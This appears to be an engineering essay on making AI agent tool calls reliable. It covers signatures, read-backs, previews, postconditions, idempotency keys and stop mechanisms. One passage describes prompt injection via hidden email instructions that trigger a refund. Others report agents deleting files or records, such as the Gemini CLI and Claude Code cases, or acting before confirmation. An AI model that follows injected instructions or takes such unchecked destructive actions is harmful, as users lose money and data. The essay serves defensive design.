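A plain hash protects against accidents but not against attackers, because anyone who changes the call can also compute a new hash. A keyed signature prevents this by mixing in a secret. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes a system called AttestMCP that computes

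σ = HMAC(*K*, session ‖ tool ‖ hash(arguments))

where HMAC is a standard way of combining a hash with a secret key *K*, and ‖ means that the parts are joined together. Someone who intercepts the refund and changes 40 to 4000 can't produce a matching σ without the key. Including the session and the tool prevents the attacker from reusing the signature for a different tool or in another session.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) also puts the request into a canonical form before signing it, so differences in spacing or field order don't invalidate the signature. It adds a timestamp so the receiver can reject an old request that someone resends. But if the model itself writes the refund request again after a timeout, the new request gets a fresh timestamp and a valid signature.

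A valid signature doesn't show that the model should have made the call. An email might contain hidden instructions to refund a stranger's order, a trick called prompt injection. If the model follows them, the call goes through the ordinary client and gets a valid signature. AttestMCP therefore also checks calls against a table of permitted tools and arguments, fixed before the model reads any untrusted text. But if the table permits refunds in general, the stranger's refund passes both checks.

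The meaning of a call can also change while its text stays the same. Suppose the refund service switches from euros to cents and updates its tool description, but the model wrote its call after reading the old one. The model's amount of 40 arrives exactly as sent, but it now refunds €0.40 instead of €40. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) addresses this by attaching to each tool a signed credential containing a hash of the description the model was given. If that description no longer matches the current one, the system rejects the call before the tool runs. The model can then read the new description and write 4000.

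This helps only if the description changes along with the service. If the developers change the unit in the code and leave the description alone, the hashes still match. They also match if the description never mentioned cents and the model wrote 40 from the start, meaning dollars. Every hop preserves the number, the signature is valid, and the customer gets 40 cents instead of 40 dollars.

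## The view that the call should be repeated back before it runs

Reading the call back before running it could have prevented the 40-cent refund, even though the call arrived exactly as sent. Pilots and power-grid engineers have used similar checks for decades, and researchers have counted how often these checks fail in aviation.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) notes that US rules make this check the controller's job. A mistake in the pilot's repetition is called a read-back error, and the controller's failure to correct it is called a hearback error. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a pilot repeated "heading 330" as "30", which is 60 degrees off.

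Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 47 hours of tape from centres that handle aircraft between airports. Pilots read back 27 of 3,576 instructions wrongly, and controllers missed only three of the 27. Near airports, controllers missed a much larger share. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, found 81 wrong read-backs after 9,409 instructions, and controllers missed 32 of them.

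| Value | Wrong read-backs | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 29 | 16 |
| Radio frequency | 21 | 5 |
| Altitude | 14 | 3 |
| Speed | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch wrong altitudes and frequencies more often because they routinely assign the same ones. But expectations can also make them miss errors, since people tend to hear what they expect. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back 310 as the speed and 210 as the heading, and the controller didn't notice.

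Pilots make more read-back errors on long instructions. In the en route study, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. Near airports, pilots gave only a partial read-back to 26% of instructions and a bare acknowledgement, such as "roger", to another 5%. A "roger" gives the controller nothing to check, and a later study for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts a missing read-back as a separate type of communication error.

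Sometimes the wrong pilot reads back an instruction. In one case, a controller told flight 203 to turn and descend, and flight 785 of the same airline read the instruction back. The values were all correct, so only the flight number revealed the mistake. An agent that emails the wrong Alex makes much the same error, and a read-back can expose it only if it identifies the recipient.

The error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, found fault with about 71% of pilots' responses, but most of these only left something out. About 4% contained a changed or swapped value. Chen and colleagues cite another study in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers failed to correct 92% of those. A difference in method may explain the gap between the studies.

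Many omissions are harmless. In one of the exchanges that Chen and colleagues analysed, a pilot left out a right turn, probably because it was the only sensible way to the destination, and the controller didn't correct it. Similarly, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) gives rules for judging read-backs that don't count a hesitation like "ehm" as an error. Read-backs from tools are easier to check than speech because tools can report values in fixed fields, which a program can compare one by one. But software does fairly well even with speech. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes a system that detected 81% of wrong read-backs in real recordings.

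Uncaught read-back errors at airport towers rarely lead to a runway incursion, meaning an aircraft on a runway without permission. Chen and colleagues estimate one incursion for every 163,000 hearback errors, though the estimate is rough. Controllers keep watching the aircraft after the read-back, which gives them a second chance to catch a mistake, but no one watches most refunds this way.

### Selecting a switch before operating it

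A power company's control centre opens and closes circuit breakers at distant substations. The DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) describes DNP3, a protocol for sending such commands, used mainly by electricity and water companies. In some older protocols, one changed bit could make a device operate the wrong switch. According to the group's *DNP3 Specification Volume 1, DNP3 Introduction* (2002), utilities therefore began to demand a two-step procedure in their contracts, under the motto "I tell you twice".

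Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations* sets out the steps:

1. The control centre sends a "select" message with everything the device would need to carry out the command.
2. The device sends the same content back but doesn't act on it.
3. The control centre compares the reply with its original message. If they are identical, it sends the content again as an "operate" message.
4. The device compares "operate" with "select", acts only if they match, and confirms.

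The device also starts a timer when it receives the "select". It rejects an "operate" that arrives too late or has no matching "select". One protective relay's public *DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings* allow 10 seconds.

The procedure is optional. Software Toolbox's own product sends a single direct command by default, which saves bandwidth but gives up the comparison.

Select-before-operate is good at catching changed bits, but the device only echoes the command. Like a hash of the arguments, the echo confirms what arrived but doesn't show how the device will interpret it. For example, the field for how long an output stays on is in milliseconds. An engineer who wants five seconds and enters 5 will get 5 back, and the output will stay on for only five milliseconds. The echo would also match if the engineer had picked the wrong breaker.

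### Three read-backs of one refund

A read-back of the 40-cent refund could come from any of three places.

| Who produces it | What it comes from | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its plan | "I'll refund €40 on order 1182." |
| The harness | The emitted call | "refund_order: order 1182, amount: 40" |
| The tool | The received call, as the tool interprets it | "Refund €0.40 to Alex Chen for order 1182" |

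The model's sentence would expose a misunderstanding of the request, such as a plan to refund €400. But the model believes its call will refund €40, so its sentence is based on the same mistake as the call.

The harness displays the value it's about to send. This would reveal a call that contradicts the plan, or one that the output limit cut from 4000 to 400. It wouldn't reveal an amount sent in euros to a service that expects cents, because a user who has just asked for €40 expects to see 40. Someone who knew the service well might notice the error. The harness's developers could also add a conversion to the display, but they would then be keeping their own copy of the service's rules, which could become outdated without anyone noticing.

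Only the tool's version shows the error, and only if the tool puts its interpretation in words the user can check. If it replied "amount 40 accepted", it would be echoing the call like a DNP3 device, and the user would not see the error. Here the currency sign exposes it. With a wrong order number, the customer's name would expose the error, and with the lamp that the customer kept, a line about returning it to stock would.

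A read-back in the tool's terms would also have helped with some larger mistakes. In the PocketOS case, the agent had only a volume identifier, and a read-back that included the word "production" would have contradicted its guess. In a task from *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), one agent was supposed to change a contact's email preferences but deleted a user from the database instead. A read-back that began with "Delete" would have looked wrong to anyone who knew the task.

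The tool can't check its own read-back against the user's request, because it doesn't have the request. A person or a model that has it must make the comparison.

### What a tool needs for a preview

In a dry run, a tool goes through its normal checks and calculations, stops before it changes anything and reports the effect the call would have had. A preview presents that report for approval. The shop's service could offer a tool named `preview_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount and returns something like this:

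```
{
  "preview_id": "pv_58",
  "effect": "Refund €0.40 to Alex Chen for order 1182",
  "total_refunded_after": "€0.40",
  "return_to_stock": "yes (default)",
  "order_version": 7,
  "expires": "14:15"
}
```

The model or the user notices the wrong amount, and the model requests another preview with 4000. Once the user approves it, the model calls `commit_refund` with only the new preview's ID. Because that call contains no amount, the model can't get the amount wrong between approval and execution. If the service accepts each ID only once, a retry after a timeout can't pay the customer twice.

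To repeat a call back before running it, the service must work out the call's effect without writing anything, fill in default values, look up names for identifiers and store the planned action until someone approves it. Many tools have a simpler option, an argument such as `dry_run`, but the model then has to write all the arguments again for the real call and may write them differently. Truncation can also remove `dry_run` itself. A separate preview tool that can't change anything avoids both problems.

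*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes a working prototype of a chat application whose assistant can rename conversations, change settings and edit stored memories. When the assistant proposes a change, a card shows the target and, where available, the old and new values. The application makes the change only after the user accepts it.

Confirmation requests in the Model Context Protocol can also support previews. An example in the release candidate pairs the question "Delete 3 files?" with a block of encoded text that records the server's progress. The client returns this block unchanged with the user's answer. The block decodes to a step number and the names of three files, a, b and c. It has no signature, so a server that relied on such a block would need to add one to stop a client from swapping in other files after the user had approved.

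The new version also restricts servers to asking such questions while they are processing a request from the client, so a confirmation prompt always stems from something the user or the agent started. An official extension, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interactive page for the application to display. The refund service could use it to design its own approval card, with the amount in euros.

### How agents ask for confirmation now

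MCP advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, which is in effect a read-back by the harness. Benchmarks for customer service agents mostly rely on the model to do the read-back.

*τ-bench* (2024) tests models as service agents for a shop and an airline. The airline's policy requires the agent, before any change to the booking database, to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" (quoted in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, 2025). A tool description for the shop contains a similar instruction to ask for an explicit yes or no.

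The airline policy also forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool at the same time. This is useful because it stops an agent from asking for confirmation while it's already acting, as one did in the inbox experiment.

Since the model lists the details, the user approves a restatement of the model's plan. If the airline's refund tool took amounts in cents and the model sent dollars, the user would approve the right amount and receive a hundredth of it. The rule is also an instruction in the prompt, so it depends on the model following it.

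When users approve a call in writing, they can add requests to the approval. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) includes a conversation in which the agent asks a customer to reply "yes" to a cancellation. The customer agrees and, in the same sentence, asks for a full refund to the original payment method. A harness that recorded only the approval would lose the refund request. An approval button is less ambiguous, but the user then needs another way to correct a detail.

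Agents also ask clarifying questions, such as which Alex the user means, before the model writes the call. These questions don't replace a preview because they can't show how the tool will interpret the finished call.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) distinguishes exchanges that a written policy requires, such as a confirmation before a cancellation, from optional questions about a customer's preferences. The optional questions must fit within a budget of interruptions. This division seems sensible because a harness that counted both against one budget might skip a required confirmation after too many minor questions.

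In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), agents follow learned rules for asking users questions. Some of these would suit a read-back well, such as asking one clear question at a time and offering lettered options to users who can only choose from a list. Under another rule, agents don't ask amateur users for specific dates or times. That may be reasonable when the agent is collecting information, but in a confirmation the exact date is often what the user most needs to check.

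Voice assistants can also mishear a name or number before the model has planned anything. In aviation, Prinzo and colleagues looked at 112 cases in which pilots asked a controller to repeat something, and about two-thirds involved a message with the name of a place or facility. They recommend that controllers repeat such names and spell them out if necessary. A telephone assistant could do the same with a surname before it searches for the order.

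Nobody seems to have published counts like aviation's for agents, so it's unclear how many wrong tool calls these confirmations stop in practice.

### Changes between approval and execution

An approval can be out of date by the time the tool acts on it:

```
14:00  The preview shows a €40 refund, with no earlier refunds.
14:02  A colleague refunds €40 by hand.
14:03  The user approves the preview.
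14:03  The service refunds another €40.
```

The preview was accurate at 14:00 but out of date by the time the user approved it at 14:03, and the user would probably have said no to a current one. The call itself can also change after approval. If the harness stores only that the user approved "a refund on order 1182", the model might then write a different amount and use the same approval.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact call and to the state that the user saw. Let *h* be a hash of the approved arguments, *v* the version of the order at the time of the preview and *t* the deadline. The service then runs the call only if

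hash(arguments now) = *h*, version now = *v*, and time now ≤ *t*

In the timeline above, the colleague's refund raises the order's version from 7 to 8, so the service rejects the approved call and returns a new preview showing that the customer already has €40. The service must check the version and make the refund in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the colleague's refund could still go through between the check and the approved refund.

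DNP3 devices check that the two messages match and that the second one arrives in time. Little is likely to change at the substation within a 10-second limit, although the limit wouldn't detect any change that did happen. Shop staff need longer than that to approve a refund, and the version check matters more the longer people take to answer.

If every edit to an order creates a new version, a colleague who corrects a typo in a note will also cancel the approval, and the user will have to approve the same refund again. The service could create a new version only for changes to the payment, the customer or earlier refunds, but then its developers would have to think of every field that might matter.

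If something has no version number, such as another company's web page, a tool can repeat the preview just before it acts and compare the result with the preview the user approved. The page could still change in the short time between the comparison and the action. The chat application in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* makes a similar comparison for its revert button, which is available only if the current state still matches what the assistant's change produced, so reverting can't overwrite the user's later edits.

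### Previews that don't match the action

An instruction can be read back correctly and still be carried out wrongly. Cardosi and colleagues describe a pilot who repeated a radio frequency correctly, dialled a different one and had to call back to ask for the correct frequency again.

A preview may not match the action if separate pieces of code produce them. Suppose a shop's developers write a preview function that prints the amount with a euro sign, while the refund function passes the same number to a payment company that counts in cents. The user approves "Refund €40" and the customer gets €0.40. This is arguably worse than having no preview, because the preview gives the user a reason to trust the result.

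The safest design calculates the action once, shows it to the user and then executes that stored action. A database tool can also make the change inside a transaction, list the rows that changed and cancel the transaction before anything becomes permanent.

Payments and emails don't allow this, because nobody can cancel a message once it has been sent. A preview has to stop before sending, so it covers only the programs that run before then. In the example, the shop's own tool produces the preview, but the payment company decides what 40 means. The read-back should therefore come from the last program that interprets the value. If the payment company doesn't offer previews, the shop can test its conversion on a small real refund and check what the customer received. Even in power-grid control, Software Toolbox's product has a setting that rereads the outputs after a command to confirm their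 state.

### Details missing from the summary

The question "Delete 3 files?" is accurate but doesn't name the files. A user who expects to lose three old drafts will say yes, even if one of the files is the shop's price list. In MCP's example, the server had the names, as the encoded block shows, but didn't include them in the question.

If a model writes the summary, it may leave out a detail that seems unimportant, as happens in compaction. A fixed template is more reliable because the tool's developers decide in advance which values the user must see, and the tool fills them in every time, including defaults that nobody mentioned.

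A read-back can't include everything, however. Prinzo and colleagues recommend no more than three topics in one radio message, because pilots make more errors with longer messages. A shop assistant can reread a screen, so the limit needn't be that low, but one wrong value is easy to miss among 20 correct ones, especially for someone who approves refunds all day.

Which details matter depends on the action. The number of recipients would have been enough to show the problem with the recall notice that went to every customer. A user who is deleting files needs to see their names, because the count is little help. When an action affects many records, the user may need both. The assistant in the chat application can find every conversation that still uses an outdated model and list the titles as links, so the user can open any of them before approving a change to all.

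## The view that the result should be read back after it runs

The service can still fail after an accurate preview, so people who favour read-back after acting count an action as done only when a person or program has checked the result. Network engineers argued for this long before language models existed.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return wrong data, a program may garble the data in memory, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash halfway. Engineers could protect each step separately, but some steps depend on programs that other people wrote. They could instead check the copy at the end. B reads the copy back from its own disk, computes a checksum and sends it to A. If this checksum differs from that of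 the original, the copying starts again.

This check covers all of these threats. It's necessary even with a perfect network, because a network can't correct a bad disk. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the programs at the two ends can guarantee the whole job, and that protection along the way mainly improves performance. For example, if a network loses one message in 100, a file of 1,000 messages arrives whole about once in 23,000 attempts, so repairing single losses along the way avoids resending the whole file thousands of times.

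A network at M.I.T. verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its local networks, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its own memory, where no checksum protected them. This corrupted source files of an operating system. Because nothing checked the files after they arrived, their owners had to find the damage by comparing them with old listings.

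The same argument applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified the sender when a message had reached the target computer. Applications had little use for this, because the computer could still fail before acting on the message. They needed to know whether the action had been carried out, which only the target application could confirm. When a refund tool returns "ok", it's worth finding out whether that means the request was received or the refund was made.

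Copying a file again does no harm, since the original is still on A and the new copy replaces the bad one. But sending a refund again can pay the customer twice, so the check has to establish what happened before anything retries.

### A postcondition for the refund

To check the result, the harness needs a postcondition that is true only if the action worked. Let *R* be the set of refunds on order 1182 that the payment service has recorded since the user said yes. A postcondition for the €40 refund is

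|*R*| = 1, and the refund *r* in *R* has *r*.amount = 4000, *r*.currency = EUR and *r*.status = paid

where |*R*| is the number of refunds and the amount is in cents. Each part excludes a different mistake, as a comparison with two simpler checks shows.

| What happened | "A refund exists" | "The amounts add up to 4000" | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40, once | pass | pass | pass |
| €0.40, once | pass | fail | fail |
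| €40, twice | pass | fail | fail |
| $40, once | pass | pass | fail |
| No refund | fail | fail | fail |

Checking only that a refund exists would detect a lost request but accept the 40-cent refund and the double refund. The time limit on *R* also matters, because if the customer had already received €10 last week for a different reason, a check on the order's total would fail even though the new refund was correct.

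The expected value in a read-back check, such as an invoice amount of 4000, has to come from what the user asked for. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, gives a postcondition for recording an invoice, which requires the amount in the database to equal the amount in the call. This would detect an amount that changed between the call and the database, but not a call in which the model had already written 40 instead of 4000.

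A postcondition also covers only the records it mentions. If the model refunds order 1128 instead of 1182, the check on 1182 finds no refund and reports a failure. A retry with the right number would then satisfy the postcondition, but the other customer would still have €40. To find this mistake, the harness would have to list every refund the agent had made since the approval.

### Verifying before a retry

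Mansoor and colleagues put such a check in a wrapper around the tool. It deals mainly with calls that time out after the harness has sent them. The wrapper works as follows:

1. It sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that on and stops.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and then checks the postcondition. The check only reads data, so repeating it is safe.
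4. If the verdict is "true", the action worked, and the wrapper reports success without a retry.
5. If the verdict is "false", the wrapper sends the call again with the same key.
6. If the verdict is "unknown", the wrapper sends nothing and goes on to the next round, if any remain. After the last round it reports failure.

The check has a third verdict because a failed lookup isn't evidence of a failed refund. If the order system is down, a check with only two verdicts would have to return one of them without evidence, and "false" would trigger a second refund.

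The algorithm doesn't check anything when the tool reports success, so it would accept the 40-cent refund. It would also accept a reply that reports success after only part of the work is done, although the paper lists this among the failures it is meant to address. A harness can close this gap by checking the postcondition after every consequential call.

The other gap is at the end of the loop. With a limit of one retry, as in the experiments, the printed algorithm sends the call a second time and then reports failure without checking the outcome. A user who is told that the refund failed may well issue another one by hand. This gap wouldn't have lowered the success rates in the experiments, because they depended on the final state of the simulated world, not the wrapper's report.

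### Results in a simulator

The agents in the experiments ran on one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and used simulated tools. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to enter an invoice in a table, create a matching record and mark that as recorded. The simulator injected faults at three levels. The highest level had a 35% chance of a timeout after dispatch, 25% of an update that wasn't visible yet, 15% of partial success and 10% of a conflict with another change. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, and both methods faced the same sequence of faults.

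| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The invoice rows are a good reason to count duplicates separately. The baseline nearly always reached the right final state, but at the high fault level it repeated an action in three runs out of four. A benchmark that checked only the final state would have missed the repeated actions.

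The comparison favours the wrapper, however, because the baseline's prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. An agent without such instructions might sometimes look up the record before retrying. The samples are also small. Mansoor and colleagues write that the drop in duplicates is significant in all settings, but in the customer task the p-values at the low and medium levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

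The wrapper's 100% success rate in the customer runs at the high fault level is also odd, because the wrapper caused duplicates in 20% of those runs and the task demanded exactly one message. The paper's postcondition for this task covers only the customer's status and activation time. A run with a second welcome message would still pass, so the 100% is probably too high.

A separate run on the customer task tested which part of the wrapper helps. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of cases and the full method in about 72%. A version that checked after an ambiguous reply but never retried succeeded in about 80%, and it produced duplicates in 20% of cases, compared with 28% for the full method. Successes and duplicates add up to 100% in all three versions, which suggests that a duplicate did count as a failure here. The difference between 80% and 72% may be chance, but retrying showed no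 measurable benefit in this test.

For refunds, checking without retrying seems a sensible default. If the check finds no refund, the harness can report this to the user and let them decide whether to retry. A late refund annoys the customer, but the shop can still send it, whereas the shop may never recover the money from a duplicate.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key moves part of the problem to the service. When a request arrives, the service looks up the request's key. If the key is new, the service stores it, carries out the action and saves the reply. If the key is already there, the service returns the saved reply without repeating the action. The service has to record the key and the refund in one indivisible step, because a crash between the two could leave a refund and no key, or the reverse.

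Saltzer and colleagues explain why the network can't remove every duplicate request. It can remove copies it made itself, but if an application sends a request again, the repeat looks like a new message. Only the application has the information to identify both requests as the same action.

The difficulty is deciding which requests are the same action. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as

*k* = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

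where the payload is the content of the call and the time bucket is the current interval of, say, five minutes. This can go wrong in both directions.

Two separate actions that the user intends can get the same key. Suppose order 1182 contained two identical lamps, both scratched, and the shop agrees to refund €40 for each. The assistant issues two refunds a minute apart. The agent, the action and the payload are identical, and the bucket probably is too. The service treats the second refund as a repeat and returns the saved reply from the first, so the assistant reports €80 in refunds although the customer receives only €40.

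One intended action can also get two keys. The wrapper avoids this as long as it keeps the key in memory and passes it to every attempt. But if the harness restarts, or the model writes the call again, a program has to recompute the key. With five-minute buckets, a retry 30 seconds later has a 30/300, or 10%, chance of falling into the next bucket. Longer buckets make this rarer but merge more actions that should stay separate, so no length solves both problems. The model may also reword the payload. If it first gives the reason "late delivery" and then "delivery was late", the hashes differ and the service pays twice.

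It's safer to create a random key once for each action the user approves, and to store it with the approval. The two lamps then have two approvals and two keys, and every attempt at the same approved action uses the same key, even if the time or wording changes. The preview ID described earlier would work as this key.

Keys ensure that a 40-cent refund happens only once, but they don't detect that it should have been €40. They also work only if the service supports them. If it doesn't, a check before the retry can miss the first request, which may be stuck in a queue and go through just after the check.

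The simulated wrapper used keys but still caused duplicates in 20% of runs at the high fault level. If the tools had honoured these keys, a resend with the same key could not have had a second effect. Either the tools ignored the keys, or the model wrote some calls again from scratch and those calls got new keys. The paper doesn't explain which.

### Stale reads and partial success

Many services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another. A stale read is a lookup that reaches a copy without the latest change. It can cause the very duplicate that the check is supposed to prevent:

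```
 0 s   The harness sends the refund call.
 2 s   The service refunds €40 and updates its main database.
30 s   The harness stops waiting.
31 s   The check reads a copy that is one minute behind.
       It finds no refund, so the verdict is "false".
32 s   The harness sends the call again.
```

Finding the refund is good evidence that it happened, but not finding it shortly afterwards proves little. A verifier should therefore return "unknown" when it finds nothing, and "false" only after the longest delay the service normally has. Reading the main database is better still, if the service allows it.

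Repeating the lookup in quick succession doesn't help much, because the results aren't independent. In the timeline above, three checks within a few seconds would all read the same outdated copy. If each check instead had an independent 25% chance of being stale, all three would be stale only 1.6% of the time. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their wrapper can't prevent errors when the verifier reads an old state.

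A check can also wrongly return "true". If a colleague refunded the €40 by hand while the harness was waiting, the check would find that refund and count it as the agent's own. The customer would still have the right amount here, but in the two-lamp case the same mistake would leave one refund unpaid. Storing the idempotency key in the refund record lets the check tell the refunds apart.

Partial success means that an action had only some of its effects. Suppose `refund_order` should pay the customer, restock the lamp and send a confirmation, but the stock system fails after the payment. A postcondition that covers all three effects is now false. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper in the algorithm above runs the whole call again, which pays the customer twice if the service ignores the key. If the service honours the key, it may just return the saved reply from the first attempt without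 restocking the lamp. A better verifier checks each effect separately, so the harness can retry only those that are missing. This requires a tool that can restock the lamp without issuing another refund.

### Contracts for tools

Somebody has to write the postconditions, and an agent with hundreds of tools needs hundreds of them. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a program can't derive them from the call alone, because they contain knowledge about the task.

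*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a contract, written {*P*} *t* {*Q*} in a notation based on Tony Hoare's 1969 work on program correctness. The precondition *P* must hold before tool *t* may run, and the postcondition *Q* must hold for its result. ToolGate keeps a list of verified facts, each with a name, a value and a type. It rules out tools whose preconditions the list doesn't satisfy, runs one of the others and tests the result against *Q*. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the list. Otherwise, it discards the result and tries another tool.

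On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real MCP servers, ToolGate with GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of tasks on average, compared with 51.5% for the best rival method. Removing preconditions lowered ToolGate's score to 52.5%, and removing postconditions lowered it to 46.2%, so the check on the result contributed more. The contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% before they ran and 11.8% afterwards. More than half of the later rejections were for empty results, which tools often return with a success code.

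The task groups are small. On the 33 repository management tasks, the lead over the best rival is only two tasks. The paper's conclusion and limitations also describe a benchmark for deciding when a model should refuse to use a tool, which isn't what the rest of the paper is about. The results therefore deserve some caution until other people have repeated them.

ToolGate is less suitable for refunds than for searches because its postconditions test what the tool returned, and nothing separately checks what happened outside the tool. In a search, only the returned data matter. A refund tool, however, can return a well-formed confirmation even if the bank later declines the payment.

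The other problem is that trying another tool after a rejection can repeat an action that has already happened. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. A tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the contract also requires the humidity, so ToolGate rejects this usable answer and calls another weather service. That adds one lookup. But if a refund tool paid the customer and then left a required field out of its reply, trying another refund tool would pay the customer again.

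A language model could do the checking instead of hand-written rules. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model judges whether each result completes the step, fits the arguments, comes from a valid execution and respects the constraints. If the result fails, the judge's explanation goes to a planning model, which may revise the plan up to three times. The full system completed 84% of 50 real-world tasks, compared with an average of 22% for three commercial models, but this comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

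Such a judge saves the work of writing a check for every tool. But it receives the tool's result, the planned step and the schema, so it can't independently check what happened either. If the schema doesn't mention cents, the judge will pass a refund with "amount: 40". A bank audit is a better example to follow for consequential actions. As Saltzer and colleagues note, audits uncover withdrawals from the wrong account as well as technical faults. The closest equivalent for the refund is to read the amount from the payment company's own records, in a form that states the currency and unit.

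### The Gemini CLI case

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent misinterpreted that failure, and a series of further errors followed. The AI Incident Database reports that the agent allegedly carried on as if the folder existed, and that its move commands overwrote all but one of the files.

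This can happen because a move command can either move a file or rename it. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If nothing with that name exists, the command may give the file that name instead. The next file can then get the same name and replace the one before it, until only the last is left. Slashdot quotes a later message in which the agent told Gupta that creating the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful.

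The account comes from Gupta's bug report and a transcript he posted, and the agent again wrote its explanation after the fact. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* thought the explanation made no sense, but whether a move overwrites an existing file does depend on the shell and its settings. The explanation fits the fact that only one file survived, but it isn't confirmed.

If the explanation is right, checking a simple postcondition would have saved the files. After the command to create the folder, the agent could have run one more command to test whether the folder existed. It could also have moved one file and listed the folder's contents before moving the rest.

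A check at the end of the whole job, comparing file names and sizes before and after the move, would have correctly shown that nearly all the files were gone, but too late to prevent the loss. In the file transfer that Saltzer and colleagues describe, the original stays on computer A until the check has passed. An agent can get the same protection by copying the files, comparing the copies with the originals, and only then deleting the originals.

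Some actions can't be undone. By the time a check finds that an email went to the wrong Alex, he may have read it. For a large batch, the harness can at least stop after the first item and check it. If the shop owes 500 customers €40 each and the assistant confuses euros with cents, a check after the first refund catches the mistake when only one customer, rather than all 500, has received €0.40. The mistake in the recall notice was in the list of recipients, so this approach would have worked only if the tool could send the notice to a single address first. Once the notice has gone to every customer, reading back the result can only show how many of them need an apology.

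## The view that every action should be possible to stop or undo

A check finds only the errors someone thought to look for. A preview can leave out the detail that matters, and a postcondition covers only the records it mentions. The strongest case for the fourth view is that some errors will therefore get past every check, so the shop should decide in advance how much damage one of them can do. The damage depends on how fast the agent acts, how long it takes to stop, and how much of its work someone can reverse.

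Four mechanisms are available, and it's easy to confuse them because an application may label any of the first three "stop":

- A stop message is text that the model has to read.
- A cancellation request goes from the harness to a tool that is already running.
- Termination ends a program through the operating system.
- Reversal restores the earlier state, or something close to it, after the action.

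### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data, all to be done on copies. Ten went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy, and it began by clearing out the old one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the computer, in this case to the live files.

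Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had written its own Python script for the clean-up, with a guard against following symbolic links. A junction isn't a symbolic link, so the script followed it and deleted the files it pointed to. This is plausible, because Python's usual test for symbolic links, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction. The 7,332 files in the test copy and 48,218 live files also add up to the reported total of 55,550.

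But the cause, the counts and the timing all come from one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, uses the word "allegedly". No independent party seems to have examined the computer.

If the account is right, the script deleted about 48,000 / 103 ≈ 466 live files per second. If someone watching had needed ten seconds to notice the problem, understand it and press a stop button that worked instantly, the script would have deleted about 4,660 files in that time. To lose fewer than 100, they would have had to stop it within about a fifth of a second, which is hardly enough time to react to a flash of light. The rate is only an average, and the deletions may have come in bursts. But human reactions can limit the damage only when an agent works slowly, for example by deleting emails one command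 at a time, so a fast script needs an automatic limit or a way to undo its actions.

### Why a stop message may have to wait

The model receives text only when the harness sends it a request, and a simple harness adds new messages at the end of each round:

```
repeat until the model writes no more tool calls:
    send the conversation to the model
    run the tool calls in its reply
    add the results to the conversation
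    add any messages that arrived in the meantime
```

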